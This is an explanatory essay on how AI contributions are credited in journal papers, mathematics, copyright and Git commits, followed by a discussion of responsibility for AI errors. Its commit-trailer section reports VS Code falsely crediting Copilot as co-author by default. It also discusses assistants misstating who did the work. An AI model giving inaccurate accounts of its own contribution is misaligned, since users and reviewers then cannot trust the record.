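If the assistant volunteered what it had contributed, it could correct the record while the employee could still use the information. Doing so could also spoil some of the pleasure in a good result, especially if the assistant did it after every paragraph. TAI's effect on the leader isn't evidence either way, because TAI made suggestions unasked but did not claim credit for them.

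The studies in this area leave the effects of wording mostly open:

| Change | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Others learn that the user relied on AI | Yes | Less credit for good results, and a worse impression of the writer |
| The user writes or decides more | Yes | Usually more ownership |
| A capable assistant makes suggestions unasked | Yes, with videos | Lower ratings for confidence and sense of duty |
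| The assistant says "This is all your work" when it isn't | No | Unknown |
| The assistant names its own part unasked | No | Unknown |

Researchers could test the last two fairly simply by giving everyone the same assistant and task and changing only the final message. One group would read that the work was all theirs, another would read what the assistant had contributed, and a third would read neither. A week later, the researchers could ask participants whose idea the comparison was and how much the report felt like their own. They could also record which participants checked the total before sending the report.

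Assistants can give users more real ownership by leaving them more to decide. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), people's ownership ratings rose more when they had to write for themselves than when the chatbot asked for their position and then elaborated on it. Even so, many participants said the version that asked for their position gave them the greatest sense of ownership. In the survey example, the assistant could have asked "Which customers would you expect to differ?" before proposing a comparison. The employee might have thought of the same comparison, and the assistant could then have truthfully called it "your idea". Most people would rather skip such a question when writing a routine email.

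## Why journals and copyright law do not accept an AI as author

The office workers surveyed by He and colleagues tended to treat an AI that wrote a full text on request as its main author, but an academic journal would not list it as an author. Suppose the company in the survey example runs a chain of clinics, and the employee wants to publish the satisfaction survey in a medical journal. The assistant suggested the main comparison, did the analysis and wrote the text, which is more than many human co-authors do, but it still could not appear on the byline, the list of authors under the title.

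### Four criteria for authorship

The best-known standard in medicine comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

| Criterion | The assistant | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed substantially to the idea or design, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data | Yes: suggested the comparison and did the analysis | Yes: planned and ran the survey |
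| Drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content | Yes: wrote the text | Doubtful: sent it off without checking the total |
| Gave final approval of the version to be published | No | Yes |
| Agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved | No | Yes, by agreeing to do this |

The assistant meets the first two criteria, which concern contribution, so journals would still not list it as an author even if it contributed more.

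The third criterion requires approval, which means little if a refusal would change nothing. Any assistant can write "I approve this version", but if it objected to the paper, the employee could rephrase the question, start a new conversation or try another assistant until one agreed. A research group could promise not to submit anything without a model's approval, but it would be free to drop the promise. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* goes further and argues that only someone who can be morally responsible can consent to publication.

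For the fourth, suppose a reader notices the 250 extra people a year after publication. An author would have to reopen the data, find the mistake and ask the journal for a correction, which might damage their reputation. Given the files, an assistant could probably find the faulty join in a minute. But the reader cannot write to the assistant, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. A mailbox and saved files would solve some of this, but the assistant would still have no reputation or job to lose.

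*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues that even if a model can explain how it reached a result, this does not make it responsible for the result, because a model is not a moral agent. An assistant can therefore help with answerability, the part of accountability that involves explaining what happened, and still not meet the accountability criterion for authorship. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, told *The Nation's Health* that "with authorship comes accountability, as well as credit."

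The criteria can exclude the user too. An employee who only skims the text has neither drafted it nor reviewed it critically, so the paper has no legitimate author. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* describes a growing concern that researchers will put their names on work they contributed very little to, and that editors can't reliably detect this. Unlike the assistant, the employee can still fix the problem before submission by spending an afternoon reading the text carefully. ICMJE wants everyone who meets the first criterion to have the chance to meet the others.

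### What authors have to disclose

In January 2026 ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations, with rules for authors, reviewers and editors. Authors have to tell the journal at submission whether they used AI, and explain how in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and the use of AI to collect or analyse data or make figures belongs in the methods section. According to ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the disclosure should name the tool and its purpose. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and may in some circumstances count as misconduct.

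In the survey paper, the analysis therefore goes in the methods section and the drafting in the acknowledgments. The assistant's most valuable contribution, the suggestion to compare older and newer customers, is harder to place because ICMJE's examples do not include ideas. It is also the easiest to leave out, since the employee could mention it in the methods section but may not think to.

When authors acknowledge a person, ICMJE advises editors to require that person's written permission, because readers may assume that the person endorses the conclusions. Authors don't need permission from an AI assistant, and they acknowledge it to inform readers of its use, not to thank it.

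Wiley and Elsevier sometimes ask researchers for their prompts, according to Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind the workshop on contribution dissolution, objects that the prompt is only a small part of an exchange with a chatbot, which can last for days and draw on stored information about the user.

### How the rule spread

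Journals adopted these rules quickly. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers published at least four papers that listed it as a co-author, according to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026). The Committee on Publication Ethics and the World Association of Medical Editors soon ruled out AI authors. *Science* at first banned all AI-generated content, but by May 2023 ICMJE had helped shift the consensus towards allowing AI use and requiring authors to disclose it.

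*Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) gives a good idea of where journals now agree. Its authors read the instructions of 100 leading neurology journals as they stood in July 2025:

| Policy | Yes | No | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be an author | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Authors must disclose their use of AI | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| AI may help with writing | 93 | 0 | 7 |
| AI may generate content | 77 | 16 | 7 |
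| AI may generate images | 37 | 39 | 24 |

No journal allowed AI authors, though three did not mention AI and never answered the researchers' emails. This near-unanimity is slightly less impressive because three publishers (Springer Nature, Wiley-Blackwell and Elsevier) own 47 of the journals and may set one policy for many titles. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* also found that all four publishers it examined ban AI authors, although their other rules differ.

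Most of the editors questioned in *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* agreed that people must remain accountable, but they struggled to say where assistance turns into delegation. One asked, "How much drafting assistance is too much?" Requiring accountability does not set a limit, because a person can take responsibility for a paper whether the AI wrote one sentence of it or all of it.

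The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and related journals, drew its own lines in August 2026. These are the main rules for authors, as summarised in RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026):

| Use of AI | Rule |
|---|---|
| Checking grammar and spelling | Allowed without disclosure |
| Preparing the manuscript, searching the literature, translating | Allowed; disclose in the acknowledgments |
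| Research methods and charts of results | Allowed; describe in the methods section or figure legend |
| Generating or formatting references | Not allowed |
| Drafting opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments | Not allowed |
| Drafting replies to reviewers and editors | Not allowed |
| Creating or altering clinical images, video or audio | Not allowed, except as a disclosed part of the research method and for minor adjustments |

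A disclosure in the acknowledgments must state the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and what the AI did and where. The authors must also confirm that they take full responsibility for the result. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the underlying principle that authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether AI or people produced it.

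Most of the bans have a practical explanation. Editors had been receiving references to papers that do not exist, and many more opinion pieces and letters from people with no expertise in the subject. But accountability does not explain the ban on AI-drafted letters, since a doctor could check such a letter and take full responsibility for it. JAMA wants opinions to come from human insight, which is a second reason for limiting AI and would still apply if assistants could be held accountable.

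Authors do not always comply. Editage cites an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 89–90% of full-text biomedical papers in a large public archive showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. RheumNow notes that very few authors disclose their use of AI, partly because they fear that editors will judge the paper more harshly. This fear has some basis, given how readers react when they learn that a writer used AI.

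### Do human authors meet the same standard?

One objection to the rule is that human co-authors often cannot answer for the whole paper either. A surgeon who recruited patients for a trial may not know how the statistician handled missing data.

ICMJE's wording allows for this. The surgeon has to make sure that questions about the data are investigated and resolved, which may take only a call to the statistician. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for which part, and trust the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. If an assistant did the statistics, there is nobody to call, so the surgeon has to answer for that part as well, and may understand it no better than before. Replacing a human colleague with an assistant therefore leaves the remaining authors accountable for more.

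Co-authors who die before a paper is finished are a harder case for ICMJE. Journals do publish such papers, usually with a note, although a dead person can neither approve the final version nor answer questions about it. Physicists have also published papers with thousands of authors, and nobody expects each of them to be able to defend every page. In practice, then, readers seem to need only some authors who can answer for the work. If so, why not list an assistant alongside an accountable person?

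There are two fairly good replies. First, a dead colleague earned the credit while alive, and it still matters to their family and their reputation, but it is hard to see what an assistant would gain from being credited. Second, readers use a byline to see whom to hold responsible, so listing an AI could let the other authors shift blame to something that cannot accept it. There is little risk that a dead author's name would confuse readers about who is responsible.

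Neither reply is a reason to hide what the assistant did. ICMJE strongly encourages journals to publish a statement of what each person contributed, and a journal could include AI systems in that statement. This would record large AI contributions without treating the assistant as someone who can take responsibility for them.

At least one venue, Agents4Science, has required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. Researchers at Stanford University helped organise the online conference, which took place in October 2025. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and the conference accepted 48 papers. Humans could be co-authors, and people still submitted the work. The organisers wanted to find out what AI systems could do as scientists, so it made sense for the byline to show who had done the most. Readers of a medical journal rely on the byline to know who is responsible for the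 work.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

The medical rules assume that some person knows a paper's contents. In 2026 AI systems began to produce important mathematics whose contents no person knew. In October OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased internal model, each of which solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one. Almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

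OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to the model and names no person as an author of the papers. OpenAI published the papers in an online repository with rules for citing and revising them. The announcement itself lists only OpenAI as its author. A medical journal would not accept a company name alone, because ICMJE lets a group sign a paper only if the group identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility.

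Mathematicians traditionally expect even more of an author than ICMJE does. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the norm that authors should understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Authors also give talks and answer colleagues' questions. The paper is by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine prominent mathematicians and physicists who take no payment for advising AI companies. AGMAI wants a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof to follow the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks.

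For proofs that nobody understands, AGMAI asks the company to publish:

- the name of the model, the prompts and at least a summary of its reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- how it chose the problems, and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve

Like a methods section, this records the model's name and the size of its contribution without implying, as a byline would, that the model could give a seminar on the work. OpenAI consulted the group and included some of this material in its release, such as ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it had attempted.

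Three weeks later the company announced three more discoveries, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results.

Calling a proof "data" largely postpones the question of credit, because data still need a source apart from the authors who later make sense of them. A mathematician who spends six months making one of these proofs intelligible could certainly be the author of a paper that explains it, but it would be misleading to say they discovered the proof, which already existed. The word "data" also seems too modest, because a correct proof settles a question in a way that a table of measurements rarely does.

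These proofs also weaken the argument from accountability. OpenAI translated many of them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, there is much less need for a person to vouch that it is correct. But somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, and to credit earlier work. AGMAI wants companies to cite whoever first had an idea, even if the model rediscovered it independently. Lean checks neither the choice of statement nor the credit, so an accountable person is still needed, though for less than in medicine.

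It is less clear what the people involved should get credit for. Saiph Savage, a colleague of Riedl's, told Northeastern Global News that the author is now "the mind that frames the problem". This works well for someone who guides an assistant through a long project, but badly for the unit-distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's prediction about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. Erdős framed the problem decades before an AI disproved his conjecture in 2026, and he expected the opposite answer.

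Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* that a published result alone is no longer a sufficient basis for deciding who is an author or how competent that person is. A correct result used to be good evidence that its authors understood it and had contributed to it, but AI breaks that link. This affects jobs as well as authorship. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 called for academic incentives to change as the value of different kinds of work changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends crediting people for taking part in large collaborations.

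### Copyright law asks who made the expression

Copyright law excludes AI authors for a separate reason. A copyright lets its owner control the copying of a text, picture or other work, and in the United States the author has to be human.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

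The appeals court relied on how the Copyright Act treats authors. The author is normally the first owner of the copyright, so an author must be able to own property. Protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to a surviving spouse or children. A transfer of ownership requires a signature. These provisions make little sense for a machine, which the Act treats as something authors use. The decision did not depend on the quality of the picture or on who would answer for mistakes in it.

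The court did not decide how much a person must add to an AI's work to be its author. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture by itself, and he argued too late that he was the author. The Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the result to be its author, at least with the technology of the time. The same prompt can produce very different pictures, and the Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again.

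Users can still hold copyright in what they add. This covers their own text or drawings if these remain recognisable in the output, a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, and sufficiently creative changes to it. Using AI as an aid does not remove copyright from the rest of the work. The Office decides case by case, and it left open whether better tools might give users enough control through prompts. Models now follow long instructions far more closely than they did in early 2025, so its view that prompts give too little control may not last.

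Copyright law varies by country. Under the United Kingdom's copyright act of 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, not the machine. The British government has since considered abolishing this rule.

Journals and copyright law are also concerned with different parts of the work. Copyright protects how an idea is expressed but not the idea itself, so nobody could own the idea of comparing older and newer customers, whoever thought of it. ICMJE counts the conception of a study towards authorship but says that help with writing is not enough by itself. If the assistant produced nearly all of a paper's wording, the employee could therefore be its fully accountable author even though nobody owns the copyright in that wording under US law. An assistant should not infer that a user owns the copyright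 because they are the author, or the reverse.

### When the user offers a byline or asks for a disclosure

Some users will offer to list the assistant as a co-author, out of fairness or for fun. A good reply to the employee would be: "Journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, because an AI can't approve the final version or answer for it later. But I suggested the comparison and did the analysis, so the paper should say that. Would you like me to draft the disclosure?" This reply declines authorship but still acknowledges the assistant's contribution. "I'm only a tool, so this is all your work" would misstate who did what, and "I'd be honoured" would suggest that the assistant could accept.

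The assistant should also ask which journal the paper is for, because disclosure is not always enough. If the employee wants help with a letter to a JAMA journal, the assistant should mention the ban before it starts drafting. For a conference like Agents4Science, it could agree to be listed as an author as long as a person remained accountable.

A useful disclosure is specific, like the one in the neurology study. It names ChatGPT and the version, states that the authors used it only for grammar and wording, lists the tasks they did not use it for, and confirms that they reviewed every edit. By contrast, RheumNow's summary of the JAMA rules says only that its writer used AI "to research and organize this content" and is responsible for its accuracy. Readers learn who is responsible for errors, but not which tool he used or what they might want to check.

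For the survey paper, the assistant could write:

> We used an AI assistant to analyse the survey data and write the first draft. It also suggested comparing customers by how long they had been with the company. We checked the number of people in the analysis against the survey file, reviewed the text and take full responsibility for it.

The employee would need to add the assistant's name and version and, for a JAMA journal, the manufacturer and the dates of use. If the assistant is unsure of any of these, it should leave that detail blank rather than guess.

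The assistant can write the first two sentences from the conversation. The third describes what the authors did, and the assistant can't know whether they did it. It should ask, "Have you compared the number of people with the survey file?" and leave the sentence out until the employee says yes. In the survey example, the assistant would have asked this before anyone else saw the report, and answering truthfully would have required the one-minute check that the employee skipped.

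## Credit lines that coding assistants add to software

A programmer may have to decide several times a day whether to credit an assistant, whereas a researcher discloses AI use once per paper. Most software projects keep their code in Git, a program that stores each change, called a commit, with a message explaining it. A coding assistant can write both the code and the message, and some assistants add their own name at the end of the message.

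Suppose the survey analysis is a script that the company keeps in Git. Two employees fix the faulty join with an assistant's help and save the change with this message:

```
Count each customer once

The contract list has one row per contract, so the join
counted customers who had renewed twice.

Assisted-by: LLM
Co-authored-by: Priya Shah
Signed-off-by: Tom Berg
```

The last three lines are commit trailers, which name those who wrote, helped with or approved a change. Real trailers usually include each person's email address. "LLM" stands for large language model.

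| Trailer | What it asserts here |
|---|---|
| Assisted-by | A language model helped in some way |
| Co-authored-by | Priya Shah wrote part of the change |
| Signed-off-by | Tom Berg certifies that the project may use the change under its licence |

Git doesn't check whether any of this is true. Anyone can type any name into a trailer, and so can any program.

### Why an assistant cannot sign off

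The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced the sign-off in 2004, during a legal dispute over whether Linux contained code copied from Unix. Anyone who adds the line certifies a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. Roughly, they state that they wrote the change or got it from a legitimate source, and that they have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence. If the statement turns out to be false, the developers know who made it.

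The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a sign-off, because a sign-off is a legal certification that only humans can make. An assistant has no rights in the code to license, and nobody could sue it for a false statement. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. Medical journals make a similar demand of authors.

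Complying with the licence is the hard part, because a model may reproduce someone else's code from its training data and the submitter usually has no way to recognise it. The sign-off doesn't prevent this, but it establishes who must deal with the consequences.

The ban applies even when the user would happily sign. Git has an option that adds the user's sign-off automatically. An agent that uses it makes a legal statement in the user's name, perhaps about code the user has never read.

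### Copilot gets credit for other people's work

Anthropic's Claude Code by default adds a line to the commits it makes that names Claude as a co-author, though users can turn this off. The line is usually accurate, since the agent mostly commits its own work. But if a user writes a change by hand and asks Claude Code only to commit it, the line could credit Claude with code it didn't write.

Assigning credit is harder in a code editor than for an agent, because people and AI both write in the editor. In March 2026 Microsoft gave its editor, Visual Studio Code, a setting that adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits containing code from Copilot, its assistant. The setting was off at first, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*. On 16 April Microsoft changed the default from "off" to "all". The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by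 Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that a product manager proposed the change and a senior engineer approved it although it had no description.

Developers soon found Copilot credited in commits they had written entirely themselves, even with the editor's AI features turned off. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* takes its title from one of their complaints. The fear is understandable, since an employer that forbids AI tools might believe the credit line. Volunteers could also have honest work rejected because of a false credit line. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects ban or heavily restrict AI contributions.

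Dmitriy Vasyura, the engineer who approved the change, apologised. According to TechRadar, he said that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI" and that Microsoft had wanted to offer something some customers expect. *Microsoft Apologizes for Enabling AI Co-Author by Default in VS Code* attributes the false lines to bugs. Microsoft turned the setting off again in version 1.119 in May.

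Fixing the bugs would have stopped the false credit, but the tool would still have added the line without the developer's consent. A commit message goes out under the developer's name, so colleagues will read every line as the developer's own statement. Correcting the message is also awkward once other people have copied the code. An employer may have good reasons to require a record of AI use, but the developer should still see the line before it becomes permanent.

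### Should Linux name the model?

The Linux kernel's developers first faced the opposite problem, which was undisclosed AI use. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, gave a talk about a patch (a proposed change) that he had made with a language model. The Linux news site LWN reports that the model's involvement surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

Steven Rostedt suggested treating AI like another developer and crediting it whenever a person would get credit for the same help. Kees Cook (2025) replied that the kernel already had trailers for this. One was "Suggested-by: LLM", which would have suited the assistant's idea of comparing older and newer customers. Another was "Co-developed-by: LLM", but the kernel also requires co-developers to sign off. In Cook's example, the model's email address begins with "not" and ends in "legal.standing".

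The developers settled on a separate trailer, "Assisted-by", and Levin wrote the rule, which came out with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. He had not promised to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin's patch *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* was meant for the assistants too, so that they could read the instructions and comply. The rule asked for the name of the agent and the version of the model, followed by any specialised tools for analysing code. Linux kernel documentation gave this example:

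```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

In July 2026 a newer contributor, Jori Koolstra, followed the rule in some clean-up commits and set off a long argument on the kernel's mailing list. In a thread called *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Christian Brauner, who maintains some of the filesystem code, asked why anybody needed to know the exact model. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, remembered two reasons. Knowing the model would let developers find the commits that might be affected if a court ruling cast doubt on the copyright status of its output, or if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He could not guess whether this would ever prove useful in either case.

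Both uses need nearly complete records. Corbet counted 706 commits with the trailer in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Nobody knew how many commits had involved AI. If 30% had, a search for one model's code would have missed roughly five out of six cases.

Some maintainers were also removing the information. Brauner complained that the kernel's history had become "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and he had been replacing the models' names with "LLM". Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, had set up Git to delete the lines automatically. Theodore Ts'o raised the practical problem that some developers may be using unreleased models whose names are secret.

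Christoph Hellwig compared the trailer with how developers credit older tools. Someone who uses a script to replace a word in 300 files will often put the script in the commit message, so another developer can run it and get the same result. Naming a model doesn't make a change reproducible, because a model can write different code each time it receives the same prompt.

### What reviewers wanted to know

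Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, since many people ignored it and nobody could say clearly what the data were for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected. He didn't care about the model's name and said contributors could make one up, but he wanted to know when a patch involved AI so he could review it accordingly.

David Hildenbrand thought this was too little information. If the trailer was missing, he couldn't tell whether a contributor had used AI, and if it was there, he still didn't know how they had used it. Burkov asked how much AI help should require the trailer. "Assisted-by: LLM" would look the same whether a contributor had a model write the whole patch from one prompt or used it only to track down a bug and then wrote the fix by hand.

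Several developers therefore wanted the trailer to say what the model had done. Brauner quotes a message suggesting a comment such as "generate some test cases" or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Reviewers would welcome the second comment, but people who don't understand the code they submit are surely the least likely to say so.

Konstantin Ryabitsev had a more practical version, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to teach an agent to fill in the list. This saves the contributor effort, and an agent has no reputation to protect. But the agent can list only the help it knows about, so "design" will probably be missing if the contributor worked out the design with another chatbot the day before.

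On 22 July Corbet sent out the simplest option, a patch that reduced the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". He was nervous about setting policy without a consensus and asked whether the change would be enough to stop maintainers from deleting the lines. By August the Linux kernel documentation had the new wording.

It lasted about two months. In October Levin, who had written the original rule, proposed removing it. Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits he counted for Linux 7.3 had the trailer, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), and developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman now agreed the rule should be removed.

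Laurent Pinchart still thought the project needed clear expectations, even if some people disregarded them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that he would not make "stupid rules" against using particular tools, and that developers should understand what they are doing whatever they use. This is a reasonable argument against bans, but it doesn't really answer Pinchart, because people can disclose a tool and keep using it.

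The trailer was gone from the documentation by early November. Maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, and contributors are now supposed to explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that quotes LWN's report of the decision, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote a piece of defective code. The cover letter is less useful than a trailer to someone who finds a bug years later, because it isn't part of the commit, but most AI users left the trailer out, so it wouldn't have helped much either.

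The post also warns that the kernel's licence could become unenforceable in the United States if nobody can separate AI-generated code from human code. This seems exaggerated, since much of the kernel is older than any coding assistant. It could be a problem for newer parts, where a developer might have to show which lines a person wrote.

Knowing which patches involve AI may also matter less for review than it used to. Posch reports that the project now runs several AI models on each patch to look for mistakes, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

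### Bitcoin Core: no AI co-authors

On 25 July 2026, the Bitcoin Core project, which maintains the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network, added a line to its AI policy discouraging contributors from listing AI agents as commit authors or co-authors. A contributor who goes by sedited had proposed the line a day earlier in *Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors*, arguing that a commit's co-author should be able to understand the change fully. Everyone who reviewed the proposal supported it.

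The rule fits the rest of the policy. Bitcoin Core's *add an AI contribution policy* (2026), a draft from May, expects contributors to explain their changes in their own words and tells them not to paste AI answers to reviewers' questions.

One reviewer, l0rinc, said that listing an AI tool as a co-author "dissolves responsibility". He compared AI to a compiler and to the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. He had learned a testing method from a colleague and made it his own, so he saw no need to credit the colleague each time he used it. In his view, contributors who still want to credit an AI tool haven't understood its output well enough to take responsibility for it.

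The comparison with the colleague works for ideas that a programmer has absorbed, but less well for code that an assistant wrote. A programmer who copies 200 lines from a colleague can take full responsibility for the code, but should still credit the colleague for writing it, however well the programmer understands it.

l0rinc's own comment shows how to keep the two apart. He added a note that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had proofread the comment but were not co-authors, and "if the grammar is wrong, that's on me". His readers know what the models did and whom to blame for a misplaced comma.

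### Choosing what to write

Each of these designs gets something wrong:

| Design | False credit | Missing credit | Account of what the AI did | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default co-author line | Possible when it commits the user's own code | When the user turns it off or commits by hand | None | Users can opt out, but may not notice the line |
| Visual Studio Code's default in April 2026 | Yes, even with AI features off | AI code pasted from elsewhere | None | Microsoft decided for the user |
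| Linux: name of the model, later "LLM" | Unlikely | Very common | None | The contributor's choice in practice |
| Proposed for Linux: "LLM" with a list of tasks | Unlikely | Probably common | Short | The contributor's choice in practice |
| Linux now: cover letter | Unlikely | Usual in the commit itself | As full as the contributor makes it | The contributor's choice in practice |
| Bitcoin Core: no AI co-authors | Unlikely | Likely, unless the contributor mentions AI elsewhere | None | The contributor decides what else to say |

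Automatic lines may credit an assistant with work it didn't do, and when lines are voluntary, most of its work goes uncredited. An assistant can reduce both problems by drafting the line and showing it to the user before committing, though some users still won't read it. In an earlier discussion, Bitcoin Core's *add AGENTS.md* (2025), someone worried that lines added by an agent would reveal AI use that a contributor had not meant to disclose. A project member, maflcko, replied that contributors who miss such a line have failed to read their own submission. That is fair if the line is true, but it would not excuse what Visual Studio Code did.

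An assistant also has to find out which project it is working on. For the Linux kernel, it should leave the sign-off to the user and offer a sentence for the cover letter. When it fixes a bug there, it must state what it could not build or test and must never send anything itself. For Bitcoin Core, it should not list itself as a co-author, and the user should be able to explain the change without its help. If a project has no rule, the assistant can follow the user's settings, but it should tell the user about a default credit line the first time it adds one.

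The body of the message has room for more than a trailer does. For the survey script, the assistant could write:

> The join counted 250 customers twice because they had renewed their contracts. An AI assistant found the cause and wrote a fix that counts each customer once. The report now covers 1,000 customers, the same number as the survey file.

The assistant should include the last sentence only if it has rerun the report. Otherwise it should write "Not tested", which would help the next reader more than the model's name would.

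## Who is responsible when joint work goes wrong

Medical journals and the Linux kernel project hold whoever submits the work responsible for all of it. Everyone then knows whom to ask about a mistake, but blaming that person may still be unfair. In the survey example, the employee skipped a one-minute check of the assistant's calculation, so some blame seems fair. It would seem much less fair if the check would have taken two days.

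### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and have control, meaning they can choose freely between suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer explains in the manual what the machine will do, and so passes control to the operator. People who burn down their house while using a candle in the normal way are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

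Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program while running. More careful programming wouldn't have solved the problem, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias also thinks society can't do without such machines, so it will keep facing harms of this kind.

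Unlike the lift, the model behind an assistant usually doesn't keep learning while people use it. But Matthias also points out that nobody can look inside a neural network and read off what it has learned, so people have to infer this from how it behaves. That applies to assistants too, so the developer of the assistant in the survey example could not have known that it would overlook the renewed contracts that day.

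However, people can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee exactly. The employee didn't know that the join was wrong, but did know that assistants make mistakes and how to catch this one. Matthias considers and rejects having an expert verify every result, because his example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no expert is available. The employee, by contrast, could have compared 1,250 people with 1,000.

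The argument works better for the man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept, though he could perhaps have limited what the agent could sign. Matthias himself allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. In everyday joint work, somebody could often have checked the result, limited the assistant or warned the user, and in those cases there is no responsibility gap.

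### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener takes the opposite view from Matthias. He thinks many people are responsible when AI causes harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many. He calls this responsibility abundance.

Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which is owing an explanation to those harmed, whether or not one deserves blame. In his main example, taken from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be unfair to blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

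Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither of these requires fault, and neither requires that anyone could have predicted the accident. The unpredictability of AI therefore doesn't excuse the people who build and use it. Here is how the two conditions might apply to the wrong number in the survey report:

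| Party | Contributed to the error? | Had to guard against it? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes, by sending the report unchecked | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer of the assistant | Probably, if its program gave no warning about duplicate rows | Yes | Probably |
| Developer of the model | Yes, by training the model that wrote the join | Yes, in a general way | Yes |
| Colleague who keeps the list of contracts | Yes, in that the list has one row per contract | Hardly, since the list was correct | Probably not |
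| Assistant | Yes, by writing the join | Only if it can have obligations | Disputed |

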